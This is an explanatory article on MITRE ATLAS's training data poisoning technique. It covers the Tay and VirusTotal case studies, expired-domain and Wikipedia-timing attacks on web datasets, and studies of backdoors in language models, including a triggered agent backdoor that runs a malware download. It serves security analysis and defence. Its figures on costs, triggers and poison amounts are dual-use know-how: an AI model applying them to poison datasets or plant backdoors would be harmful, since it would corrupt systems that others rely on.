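# Training data poisoning in MITRE ATLAS (technique AML.T0020)

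## How MITRE ATLAS defines training data poisoning

Training data poisoning is tampering with the data, labels or feedback an AI model learns from to change how the model behaves. It is technique AML.T0020 in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains the catalogue with partners in industry, universities and government. MITRE (2023) bases ATLAS on real-world attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams (people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

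MITRE ATLAS dates from October 2020, when Microsoft and MITRE released a first version called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, according to its *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). The two organisations borrowed the layout of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, so that the many security analysts who already used it would not have to learn a second framework. The second version, released in spring 2021, introduced the present name, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, according to Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*.

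ATLAS had 30 techniques and 15 case studies in October 2021, according to MITRE's release notes, *October 2021* (2021). By September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. Companies such as JPMorganChase, Siemens and Verizon Business contribute to the work. An entry's wording can now change from one month to the next, so a security team that cites AML.T0020 should also give the release number.

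In ATLAS, a tactic is the goal an attacker pursues at one stage of an attack. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file of release 2026.07, lists 16 tactics, from Reconnaissance to Impact. A technique is a method of reaching such a goal. A case study is a real incident or a researchers' exercise; MITRE breaks it into steps and assigns each step to a technique. A mitigation is a defensive measure linked to the techniques it is meant to counter. Since September 2025, every technique has also had one of three maturity labels, defined in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI-enabled system, and "Realized" means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

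### What poisoning does to a model

Some attackers poison data to cause general degradation, making the model worse overall so that its owner can no longer rely on it. CyberDefenders' *Data Poisoning*, a glossary entry for security staff, ranks this as the easiest kind to notice. Others aim for a targeted error, where the model goes wrong on one class of input chosen by the attacker and performs about as well as before on everything else. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or a small pattern in an image. Ordinary tests seldom include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them.

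A simple spam filter might score each word by the share of training messages containing it that were spam. If "invoice" appears in 40 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones, its score is 40/50, or 0.80. An attacker then adds 90 messages that contain the word and are labelled "legitimate". The score drops to 40/140, about 0.29, and "invoice" now counts in a message's favour. Adding only 30 such messages would lower the score to 0.50, where the word counts neither for nor against a message.

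In a training set of 100,000 messages, the 90 additions are less than a tenth of one per cent, and the filter's overall accuracy would hardly change. A real filter weighs many words together, so the attacker would have to shift several. This is a targeted error, and any spammer who writes about invoices benefits from it. To plant a backdoor, the attacker would instead put a string that nobody else uses, say "qx7-lumen", into messages labelled "legitimate". The filter would learn to treat the string as a sign of legitimate mail, and only someone who knew the string could exploit the backdoor.

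The calculation is the same whether or not the 90 labels are true. The attacker may have written 90 spam messages and marked them as legitimate, in which case a careful reviewer could catch the false labels. But the messages could also be genuine business letters about invoices, in which case every label is correct and checking the labels finds nothing. Attacks that leave the labels correct are called "clean-label" attacks. An attacker who can edit existing records could instead relabel 15 of the 40 spam messages, which gives 25/50, or 0.50, with half as many changes as adding new messages would take. This requires write access to the dataset, whereas adding messages may need only a way to submit them.

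*Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry on MITRE's D3FEND site, covers label flipping, clean-label backdoors and biased sampling. Biased sampling suppresses rare but important examples so that a detector later misses the behaviour they show.

### The entry before and after July 2026

The entry dates from May 2021 and was long called "Poison Training Data". For release 2026.07, MITRE renamed it "Training Data Poisoning", rewrote the description and listed it under fewer tactics. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* page on D3FEND has a copy of the older text. The evidence for the earlier tactics comes from PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue that lists the older text under both Resource Development and Persistence.

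| | Older entry | Release 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Poison Training Data | Training Data Poisoning |
| What the attacker does | Modifies data or labels | Adds, removes or modifies samples; alters labels or annotations; manipulates feedback or data collection |
| Stage of training | Not specified | Training or fine-tuning |
| Effect on the model | A hidden vulnerability that a trigger activates later | Targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour, degraded performance, or a backdoor |
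| Route to the data | AI supply chain compromise, or access to the system | AI supply chain compromise, or access to the training pipeline |
| Tactics | Resource Development, Persistence | Persistence |

The row on effects matters most. On a strict reading, the older description covered only backdoors, because it ended with a trigger that activates the vulnerability. Neither the "invoice" attack nor an attack that simply ruins a model's accuracy has a secret trigger. Analysts could still file such cases under AML.T0020, and the name suggested they should, but the description gave them little support. The 2026 text covers all three aims and adds biased and unsafe behaviour. These effects matter for a chatbot because the damage may lie in the tone or content of an answer, and there may be no single correct label.

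The additions on method cover fine-tuning, sample removal and user feedback. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular job, and many organisations do no other training. Removing samples can do the same damage as adding them. If the attacker deletes 36 of the 40 spam messages that contain "invoice", the frequency becomes 4/14, again about 0.29, and there is no suspicious record to find. Attackers can use feedback to poison systems that keep learning in use. An attacker with enough email accounts could press "not spam" on the right messages without touching the stored dataset. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users steered through their tweets, is the best-known case of this kind.

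The definition covers only the actions of adversaries, so a dataset that is flawed by accident does not qualify, however much harm it does. It sets no minimum quantity of poisoned data. MITRE describes what adversaries "may" do to influence a model, so failed attempts could also qualify.

MITRE labels the technique "Realized" and lists it for three platforms: predictive AI (models that classify or score), generative AI, and agentic AI (systems that take actions through tools). A single real incident is enough for the label, which applies to the technique as a whole. The label therefore does not show that anyone has poisoned an AI agent's training data outside a laboratory, or that every effect in the description has occurred in practice. Neighbouring entries have lower grades. For example, "Insert Backdoor Trigger", which places a trigger in the input to a model with a backdoor, is labelled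 "Demonstrated" and listed only for predictive AI.

### Why poisoned data counts as persistence

In an ordinary break-in, persistence means keeping access after the defenders restart machines or change passwords, for example through a hidden user account. MITRE extends the idea to AI by including modified artefacts that the attacker leaves behind, such as poisoned training data.

The comparison holds in two respects. First, poisoned records that stay in a dataset will affect every model the owner trains on it, including replacements for a model that has already gone wrong. Second, the behaviour they cause can outlast the records, a point MITRE added to the description in July 2026. If the spam filter's owner discovers the intruder, locks the stolen account and deletes all 90 messages, the filter already in service will still score "invoice" at 0.29 until the owner retrains it on clean data.

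Persistence fits less well when someone poisons a public dataset from outside, because they may never have access to any victim's network and so have no foothold to keep. For example, in a case study of a web dataset with lapsed domain names, MITRE files the creation of the poisoned data under Persistence, one step before its publication and before any victim could have downloaded it. The attacker is still preparing at that point, which is what the Resource Development tactic covers.

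ATLAS probably dropped the Resource Development tactic from AML.T0020 because another entry now covers preparation. Release 2026.07 introduced "Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts" (AML.T0115) under that tactic, with sub-entries for datasets, models and agent tools. A team that reviews ATLAS one tactic at a time will now find dataset tampering under Persistence and the distribution of poisoned datasets under Resource Development.

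### Neighbouring entries

Several other entries concern poisoned data, and one attack can involve all of them. In the spam filter example, the attacker could add the 90 messages to a copy of a public email collection.

Composing the messages and their labels is training data poisoning (AML.T0020). Uploading the altered collection for others to use is a separate act, which ATLAS long listed as AML.T0019, *Publish Poisoned Datasets*. MITRE defined that technique as poisoning training data and releasing it in a public location, either as a new dataset or as a variant of an existing one. AML.T0019 is absent from release 2026.07. Its successor is evidently AML.T0115.000, "Datasets", which covers the same two cases and adds manipulated metadata. ATLAS rates the maturity of AML.T0115.000 as "Demonstrated", one grade below AML.T0020.

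When a company downloads the collection and builds it into its own data, the relevant entry is the data branch of AI supply chain compromise, AML.T0010.002, under the tactic Initial Access. The entry describes a route into the victim's systems, and poison is only one of the things that can travel along it; a dataset file may carry ordinary malware instead. Conversely, an intruder who edits a company's in-house records commits training data poisoning with no supply chain involved. MITRE also places outside labelling services here. If an attacker alters the labels that such a contractor produces, both entries apply, AML.T0010.002 for the route and AML.T0020 for the tampering. (The text of AML.T0010.002, which MITRE last edited in May 2026, still uses the name "Poison Training Data", so searches for either name remain necessary.)

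The last two neighbours belong to the Impact tactic and describe damage. "Erode Dataset Integrity" (AML.T0059) covers damage that makes a dataset less useful and less trusted, and forces its users to spend time correcting errors. This harm can occur even if nobody trains a model on the dataset. "Erode AI Model Integrity" (AML.T0031) covers a decline in a model's performance that makes its owner lose confidence in it over time. Poisoning is one cause, but an attacker can also degrade a finished model's performance by feeding it hostile inputs, without changing the training data.

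AML.T0031 fits general degradation much better than a backdoor. A filter that fails only on messages containing "qx7-lumen" shows no decline its owner would notice, and the harm comes from the mail it lets through. AML.T0015, "Evade AI Model", fits that outcome better. An analyst who looked for poisoning only where performance had declined would miss attacks designed to stay hidden.

MITRE does not always apply the techniques as clearly as it defines them. For the web dataset exercise, it assigned consecutive steps to AML.T0020, AML.T0115.000, AML.T0059 and AML.T0031, but recorded no supply chain compromise, although the attack would have worked only if a victim downloaded the data. ATLAS has separate entries for changes to a model's weights and to the documents a model uses while answering. However, "Poison AI Model" (AML.T0018.000) also includes training a model on poisoned data, so it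 overlaps with AML.T0020.

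## The Tay chatbot and the VirusTotal ransomware samples

Two real incidents support the "Realized" label on AML.T0020. In March 2016, Twitter users got Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist and antisemitic tweets within hours of its launch. In 2020, someone uploaded many altered copies of one piece of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment) to VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs. Only three of the 68 case studies in release 2026.07 of MITRE ATLAS are linked to the technique, and the third is a researchers' exercise with a web dataset.

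MITRE breaks each incident into four steps. A dash means that it recorded no step under that tactic.

| Tactic | Tay (AML.CS0009) | VirusTotal (AML.CS0002) |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Development | – | The attacker obtains metame, a tool that rewrites programs |
| AI Model Access | Users send Tay messages on Twitter | – |
| AI Attack Staging | – | The attacker makes "mutant" variants of a ransomware sample |
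| Initial Access | Users exploit the fact that Tay trains on its conversations (AML.T0010.002) | The attacker uploads the variants (AML.T0010.002) |
| Persistence | Users skew Tay's dataset towards offensive language (AML.T0020) | The variants poison the dataset that vendors' models use (AML.T0020) |
| Impact | Tay repeats such language unprompted to other users (AML.T0031) | – |

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 to chat with Americans aged 18 to 24. Its pitch, quoted in Fortune (2016), was "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". A group of users sent the bot racist messages, and it began to post similar ones. *IA y confianza* (2025), a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, recounts that Microsoft started deleting the worst tweets, but this was not enough. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, by which time Tay had tweeted more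 than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

MITRE claims that users skewed Tay's dataset with "repeat after me", a command that made the bot post whatever words followed it. Nobody disputes that Tay posted the tweets, but they don't show whether its dataset was skewed, because Tay would repeat a slur whether or not it learned from the exchange. A user who made Tay repeat a slur poisoned its training data only if Tay stored the exchange and trained on it. Otherwise, the user only abused a badly designed feature. Only Tay's later conversations with other people, or Microsoft's internal records, could show which happened.

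Microsoft publicly confirmed that the abuse was coordinated and that it had wanted Tay to improve with use. In its first statement, which Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft chatbot snafu shows our robot overlords arent ready yet* (2016) reproduced, the company blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". That phrase fits plain repetition as well as learning. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, then published an apology, which Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) quotes at length. He described "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and wrote that Microsoft had expected the AI to improve through more interaction.

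Lee did not explain what the vulnerability was, as PCWorld noted at the time. PCWorld added that "many believe" Tay learned the phrases users fed it through "repeat after me". MITRE presents the same idea as fact in its entry.

There is one good reason to give MITRE's version some credit. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the 2020 predecessor of ATLAS, already stated that the attack had poisoned Tay's training data. Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay for that project, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. ATLAS still lists Microsoft as the reporter of the case. The claim thus probably goes back to a company that could inspect Tay's data, although Microsoft's apology contained no such evidence. The entry's other references are two incident databases and a magazine article, IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s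 Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). (The AI Incident Database files that article under Incident 628, while MITRE's entry points to Incident 6, so anyone checking the case should look up both.)

#### Which tweets show learning

Many of Tay's worst tweets show no sign of data poisoning. Journalists who went through Tay's output found that much of it simply copied users, according to James Vincent of The Verge (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (Walker, 2016), published the day after the launch, also traced part of the problem to the "repeat after me" command.

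Other tweets are harder to explain this way. During an unremarkable chat, one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Nobody had dictated that sentence, so Tay must have assembled it from other material. The tweet alone doesn't show whether that material came from hostile users that day or from text that Microsoft had used before the launch. In the latter case, the reply would be a fault in the product, with no attacker involved.

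A second example points more clearly to the users. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a user told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, adding that he was not certain, and Tay soon tweeted the claim as fact. Tay dropped the user's doubt, so this was more than word-for-word copying. But the account was written nine years after the tweet and leaves open whether Tay was answering the same user. If it was, Tay may only have reworded his message, which requires no training.

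It is also unclear what "learning" meant in Tay's case. Spokane Public Radio described the bot as designed to watch what people said online and repeat those lines back. Such a bot could store users' sentences and reuse them without changing the model. That would be closer to retrieval poisoning, in which the attacker plants content that a model looks up while answering. The result for Microsoft would have been much the same, but the repair would differ. Staff could clean the store and restart the bot, whereas a model trained on users' sentences would need to be trained again from clean data.

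Microsoft staff may have written some of Tay's replies. Tay gave several users almost identical answers condemning Gamergate, an online campaign that had targeted women in the video game industry, and observers suspected that Microsoft had hard-wired the answer or was editing the tweets. Fortune reported that Microsoft had apparently not put automatic filters on racist terms, but Lee wrote that his team had done "a lot of filtering". Both can be true if the filters covered some topics and missed others. Anyone trying to infer Tay's training from its tweets is therefore working with a mixture of dictated, generated and possibly scripted text.

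MITRE also identifies the attackers more firmly than the evidence supports. Its entry lists the actor as "4chan Users", after the anonymous message board, but this attribution is likely but unproven. In 2020 the *Case Studies Page* had blamed "average users of Twitter", and Lee named no group. Statt wrote in *Microsoft apologizes for ‘offensive and hurtful tweets’ from its AI bot* that 4chan's involvement was "generally believed".

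### VirusTotal

Antivirus companies train detection models on files from VirusTotal. When someone uploads a file, the antivirus engines on the site each give a verdict, and VirusTotal shares the file and verdicts with security companies. A company can then add the file to its training data with a label, such as the name of a malware family. There are far too many files to label by hand, so companies often rely on other companies' verdicts.

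A doubtful label can spread this way. For example, five engines might recognise old code in a new file and report the same family name. A company that accepts a name once five engines agree then adopts it, and its own engine becomes the sixth to report it. A more cautious company that waits for six engines now accepts the name too, although nobody has looked at the file since the first five verdicts.

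In 2020, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They traced it to many samples that had been submitted to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, their code was between 74 and 98 per cent similar, and they all had the same compile time, which is the time stamp a program receives when its developer builds it. Criminals normally build each new version of their ransomware separately, so the identical time stamps suggested that the samples came from a single file. The researchers concluded that someone had altered that file with metame, a tool that replaces instructions in a finished program with others that should have the same effect. This changes the code but not the text strings.

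The alterations also broke many of the files, but several vendors still classified the files as members of the ransomware family. According to the summary in MITRE ATLAS, the variants "would not always be executable", while according to its final step, most of them would not run. Both wordings have appeared in the case since 3 December 2020, when the GitHub user keithmanville (2020) published a revised version in *added VirusTotal case-study*.

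Whether those labels were wrong depends on what a vendor wants them for. The files descended from the ransomware and shared most of its code, so an analyst who tracks where malware comes from could defend the family name. In that case, the attack would resemble a clean-label attack. If the label means "this program will encrypt your files", it was false for every variant that could not run.

The effect on a model could have been serious or negligible. If a vendor held 200 genuine samples of the family and took in 300 mutants, the mutants would make up 60 per cent of its examples. A model trained on them might learn the traces that metame leaves and flag harmless programs processed by a similar tool as malicious. It might also give less weight to features of the working ransomware. But if the vendor removed near-copies before training, it would lose many of the mutants, and its model might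 hardly change. These numbers are only illustrative, since MITRE's entry does not give the number of samples, the name of the family or the vendors concerned.

MITRE claims only that the variants poisoned the dataset that the models use. The entry records no impact and gives no evidence that any vendor trained a model on the files or that a model's accuracy fell. It names VirusTotal as the target, although any damage would have fallen on the vendors and their customers.

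ATLAS lists the actor as "Unknown", and the motive is also unknown. The uploader could have been someone trying to corrupt detection models, a criminal checking whether rewritten ransomware would escape detection, or a student trying out a free tool. VirusTotal is an obvious place to do either of the last two. If the uploader was only testing metame, the dataset still received bad samples, but the case would not be training data poisoning in MITRE's sense, which requires an adversary.

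All of this comes from one source. The *Case Studies Page* credits the report to Christiaan Beek of McAfee, who is also listed as a contributor to the project, but it links to no publication. The current entry has no references and gives the date only as "2020". The AI Vulnerability Database has its own record of the case, AVID (2023), but the description repeats MITRE's text. The 2020 rules for contributors may explain the lack of a published source, since they called for an attack on a production system and permission to share the information but did not require a public report.

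### How far the incidents support the "Realized" label

In both cases, the attackers submitted data through the owner's normal collection process and did not need to break into anything. Tay's users had ordinary Twitter accounts, and VirusTotal accepts files from anyone, so passwords and access controls on the training system would not have helped. MITRE accordingly files both cases under the data branch of AI supply chain compromise, although Microsoft gathered Tay's conversations itself and had no supplier in the usual sense.

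Tay's users saw its replies immediately and could adjust their next message. Whoever uploaded the ransomware could watch the verdicts change on VirusTotal's website, but would have had no direct view of the models behind them. Poisoning through user feedback is therefore easier to steer than poisoning through shared threat data. It is also easier to notice, because the public sees the results at the same time as the owner.

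Neither incident involved a trigger, so neither fitted the older description of AML.T0020 well. The July 2026 wording suits Tay much better.

MITRE has not added a real incident to the technique since. None of the 17 newest case studies, AML.CS0051 to AML.CS0067, is linked to AML.T0020, although some involve other kinds of poisoning. In AML.CS0066, researchers at the security company Radware planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which the chatbot consults while answering. AML.CS0064 concerns a backdoor in a chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the text a model reads. The backdoor leaves the model's weights unchanged. An older incident came closer to training data poisoning. In 2020 an outside security researcher gained access to the private code of the facial recognition company Clearview AI and found keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples. MITRE notes that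 access to training data would have let an attacker cause errors of their choice, but the entry records no tampering.

Tay probably meets the standard for "Realized". The attack was deliberate and coordinated, Microsoft intended the bot to improve through conversation, and at least a few of the tweets look like more than repetition. Tay alone could support the label, but it is doubtful that the VirusTotal case could, because its attacker and purpose are unknown and nobody has shown that it changed a model. Microsoft intended the case studies to help analysts plan protection and detection, and both are useful for that, but neither includes figures on how often such attacks succeed or how much poisoned data they take.

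## Poisoning datasets collected from the web

The third case study that ATLAS links to AML.T0020 is a researchers' exercise, AML.CS0025. The curators of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. Images downloaded later may differ from the ones the curators saw. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of ten such datasets an outsider could have changed, and how much it would have cost.

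### Expired domains and missing checks

Website owners rent their domain names and lose them if they stop paying. Anyone can then register the name, and the new owner decides what appears at every address under it, including those still on the dataset's list. The researchers call the attack "split-view poisoning" because the curator and people who later download the dataset see different content at the same address.

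The buyer of a domain cannot edit the dataset's captions but can use them to choose which domains to buy. Suppose 1,000 entries have captions that mention apples, and the buyer replaces all their pictures with one unrelated photograph. The captions are now wrong, although nobody has edited them, and a model trained on the download will learn to connect that photograph with apples.

A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, would expose the swap because in practice any change to the file produces a different string. If the curators publish a hash for each picture, the user's download program can recompute it and discard any picture that does not match. Only two of the ten datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, had hashes for their images, and most of the popular download scripts for those two did not check them.

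| Dataset (year) | Images, millions | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Full downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | – |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
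| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-1B-nolang (2022) | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| LAION-2B-multi (2022) | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of any of these datasets, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. (The paper's running text gives 0.02 to 0.79 per cent as the share that $1,000 would buy, slightly higher than the figures in its table.) Older datasets are generally easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its images.

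The attack works only if people are still downloading the datasets. To check this, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests that arrived over twelve months from August 2022. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's pictures on those domains, sent at least one request to each domain, and made at least half of its requests to the domains for pictures in the dataset. This rule excludes search engines and other general crawlers. The researchers counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, although the paper gives the period as six months in one place and implies twelve in another.

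The researchers measured access and did not poison anyone's model. Their servers returned "not found" for every image request. They also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed both owner and content, and found no malicious case. The only match was a speculator's domain in CC-3M that returned advertisements.

MITRE's six steps are inconsistent about whether the poisoning happened. MITRE describes poisoning and publishing the dataset as things an adversary "could" do, but states as fact in the last step that models using the dataset "are poisoned". Only the download of the dataset list, the purchase of the domains and the logging of requests took place on the public internet.

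### Is 0.01 per cent enough?

In the last step, MITRE also credits the researchers with showing that an attack can succeed when only 0.01 per cent of the data is poisoned. That figure comes from earlier work by Carlini and Andreas Terzis on models trained with 3 million captioned images, where it would be 300 images. The attacker in that work could write the captions as well as change the pictures, while someone who buys an expired domain can change only the pictures.

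Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on a model they trained on a private copy of LAION-400M. They tried to make the model assign ten pictures to a wrong category and make a safety filter flag ten harmless pictures as unsafe. For each picture, they replaced 1,000 images in the copy from domains that would have cost $1,000 to buy. The attack worked for six of the ten pictures in the category test and nine of the ten in the safety filter test.

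One thousand images are 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, a fortieth of MITRE's figure. But the researchers tested all 20 targets in a single training run to save money, so the training data included up to 20,000 swapped images, or about 0.005 per cent. Both percentages are below MITRE's figure, which MITRE credits to the wrong study. Neither is a minimum, since the paper reports only this one run and no search for the smallest amount that works.

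### Timed edits to Wikipedia

The paper's second attack, "frontrunning poisoning", does not require the attacker to buy anything. Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl its live pages, so those who train on it use snapshots that the site publishes twice a month. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before the snapshot stays in that copy permanently.

The attack works only if the attacker knows when the snapshot program will reach a given article. The program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could usually predict the time to within about half an hour. They combined this with 18 months of records on how long editors had taken to undo changes. About 32 per cent of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. From these figures they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English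 Wikipedia's articles. For other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2.

The researchers made no edits, so these figures are calculations about an attack that nobody has tried. The calculations assume that Wikipedia would not block an account that vandalised articles on this scale, which it surely would. A patient attacker who targets 50 articles is a more realistic worry than one who tries to poison all 6.5 per cent.

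### Fixes proposed and adopted

After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION sets) published hashes of their images. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that had made about three quarters of the requests they logged. Both measures are optional. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release, including Falcon RefinedWeb, did not include hashes.

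Maintainers have a reason to hesitate before rejecting every image whose hash has changed. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded most of the others for ordinary reasons, so strict checking would have thrown away 1.8 million images, nearly all probably harmless. Looser "perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a picture to fool them.

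For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying the articles into each snapshot in random order over 24 hours. They calculated that this would protect about 90 per cent of articles from a random malicious edit. The site could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before publishing it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that they adopted either change.

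The reviewers accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it exposes no new flaw. The researchers replied that the protection was missing almost everywhere. Both points are right, but the reply matters more to a security team. A team that downloads such a dataset can check whether hashes exist and whether its own software verifies them.

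### How much poison a language model needs

Hashes help only when there is a trustworthy original to compare against. Most language model training text comes from general web crawls, which have no such original. Developers who cannot keep out all poisoned data need to know how much of it is dangerous.

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for one kind of backdoor the number of poisoned documents matters instead. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They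 mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The team saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

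The spam filter from the first section suggests why. Its score for "qx7-lumen" depends only on the messages that contain that string, and no honest sender uses it, so extra clean mail cannot dilute the attack. Extra clean mail would dilute an attack on "invoice", however. With ten times as much mail, the word would appear in 400 spam and 100 legitimate messages, and the attacker's 90 additions would lower its score only to 400/590, or 0.68. Language models are far more complicated, but a rare trigger probably has the same advantage in them.

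Anthropic restricts the study's finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Teaching a model to output gibberish is easy and does little harm. The team did not give the poisoned models the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

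#### Medical misinformation

False medical claims are closer to the "invoice" example, because they compete with true statements about the same subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001 per cent of a model's training data. According to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

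That effect is modest, but it needs no trigger, so it could affect any patient who asks about the subject. The poisoned text also makes up a larger share of the training text on that subject than the small percentage suggests. The study's supplement counts medical terms in The Pile, an open collection of training text, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. An attacker who writes about one rarely mentioned drug could supply much of what a model learns about it while adding almost nothing to the size of the dataset.

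The study measured answers to test prompts and did not involve patients or a medical product in use. Alber and colleagues also proposed a defence that checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. It caught about 92 per cent of the harmful answers, but roughly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

#### Damage to overall quality

The share of training data that is poisoned does matter when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with varying amounts of corrupted text and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The drop in quality, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants.

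If the exponent a were 2, cutting the share of poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The authors prove that smooth, well-behaved models should normally give that value, but their fitted exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They suggest that rare but informative examples are responsible, since a learner that discounts extreme data to limit the poison also loses some of what those examples teach. They can work out this explanation exactly only in a much simpler model, and they apply it to language models as a hypothesis. For security teams, this means a constant 250 documents should not be expected to ruin a large model's general performance.

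### What survives further training

Two studies from 2026 examined the question that Souly and colleagues had left open. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program.

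The backdoor survived. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test requests. With a string of rare characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5 per cent. The poisoned agents did as well as unpoisoned ones on normal tasks. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in prose worked much better than imitation conversations, which makes it harder to defend against the attack by filtering out suspicious-looking text.

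But 0.1 per cent of this training set was about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 short documents and used the rare-character trigger, the agent issued the command for only 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. A similar amount of poisoned text produced a reliable gibberish backdoor in raw models but only a weak backdoor in a finished agent. Further training may not fully explain this difference, because the two backdoors were also meant to produce different behaviours.

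Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied poisoning that shifts a model's opinions instead of adding backdoors. They planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When these texts made up 0.1 per cent of the data, the largest model, before fine-tuning, preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a model trained on clean data. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

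Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the planted opinion. The difference may be because clean conversations rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn the backdoor. Nobody has settled the question, and all these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

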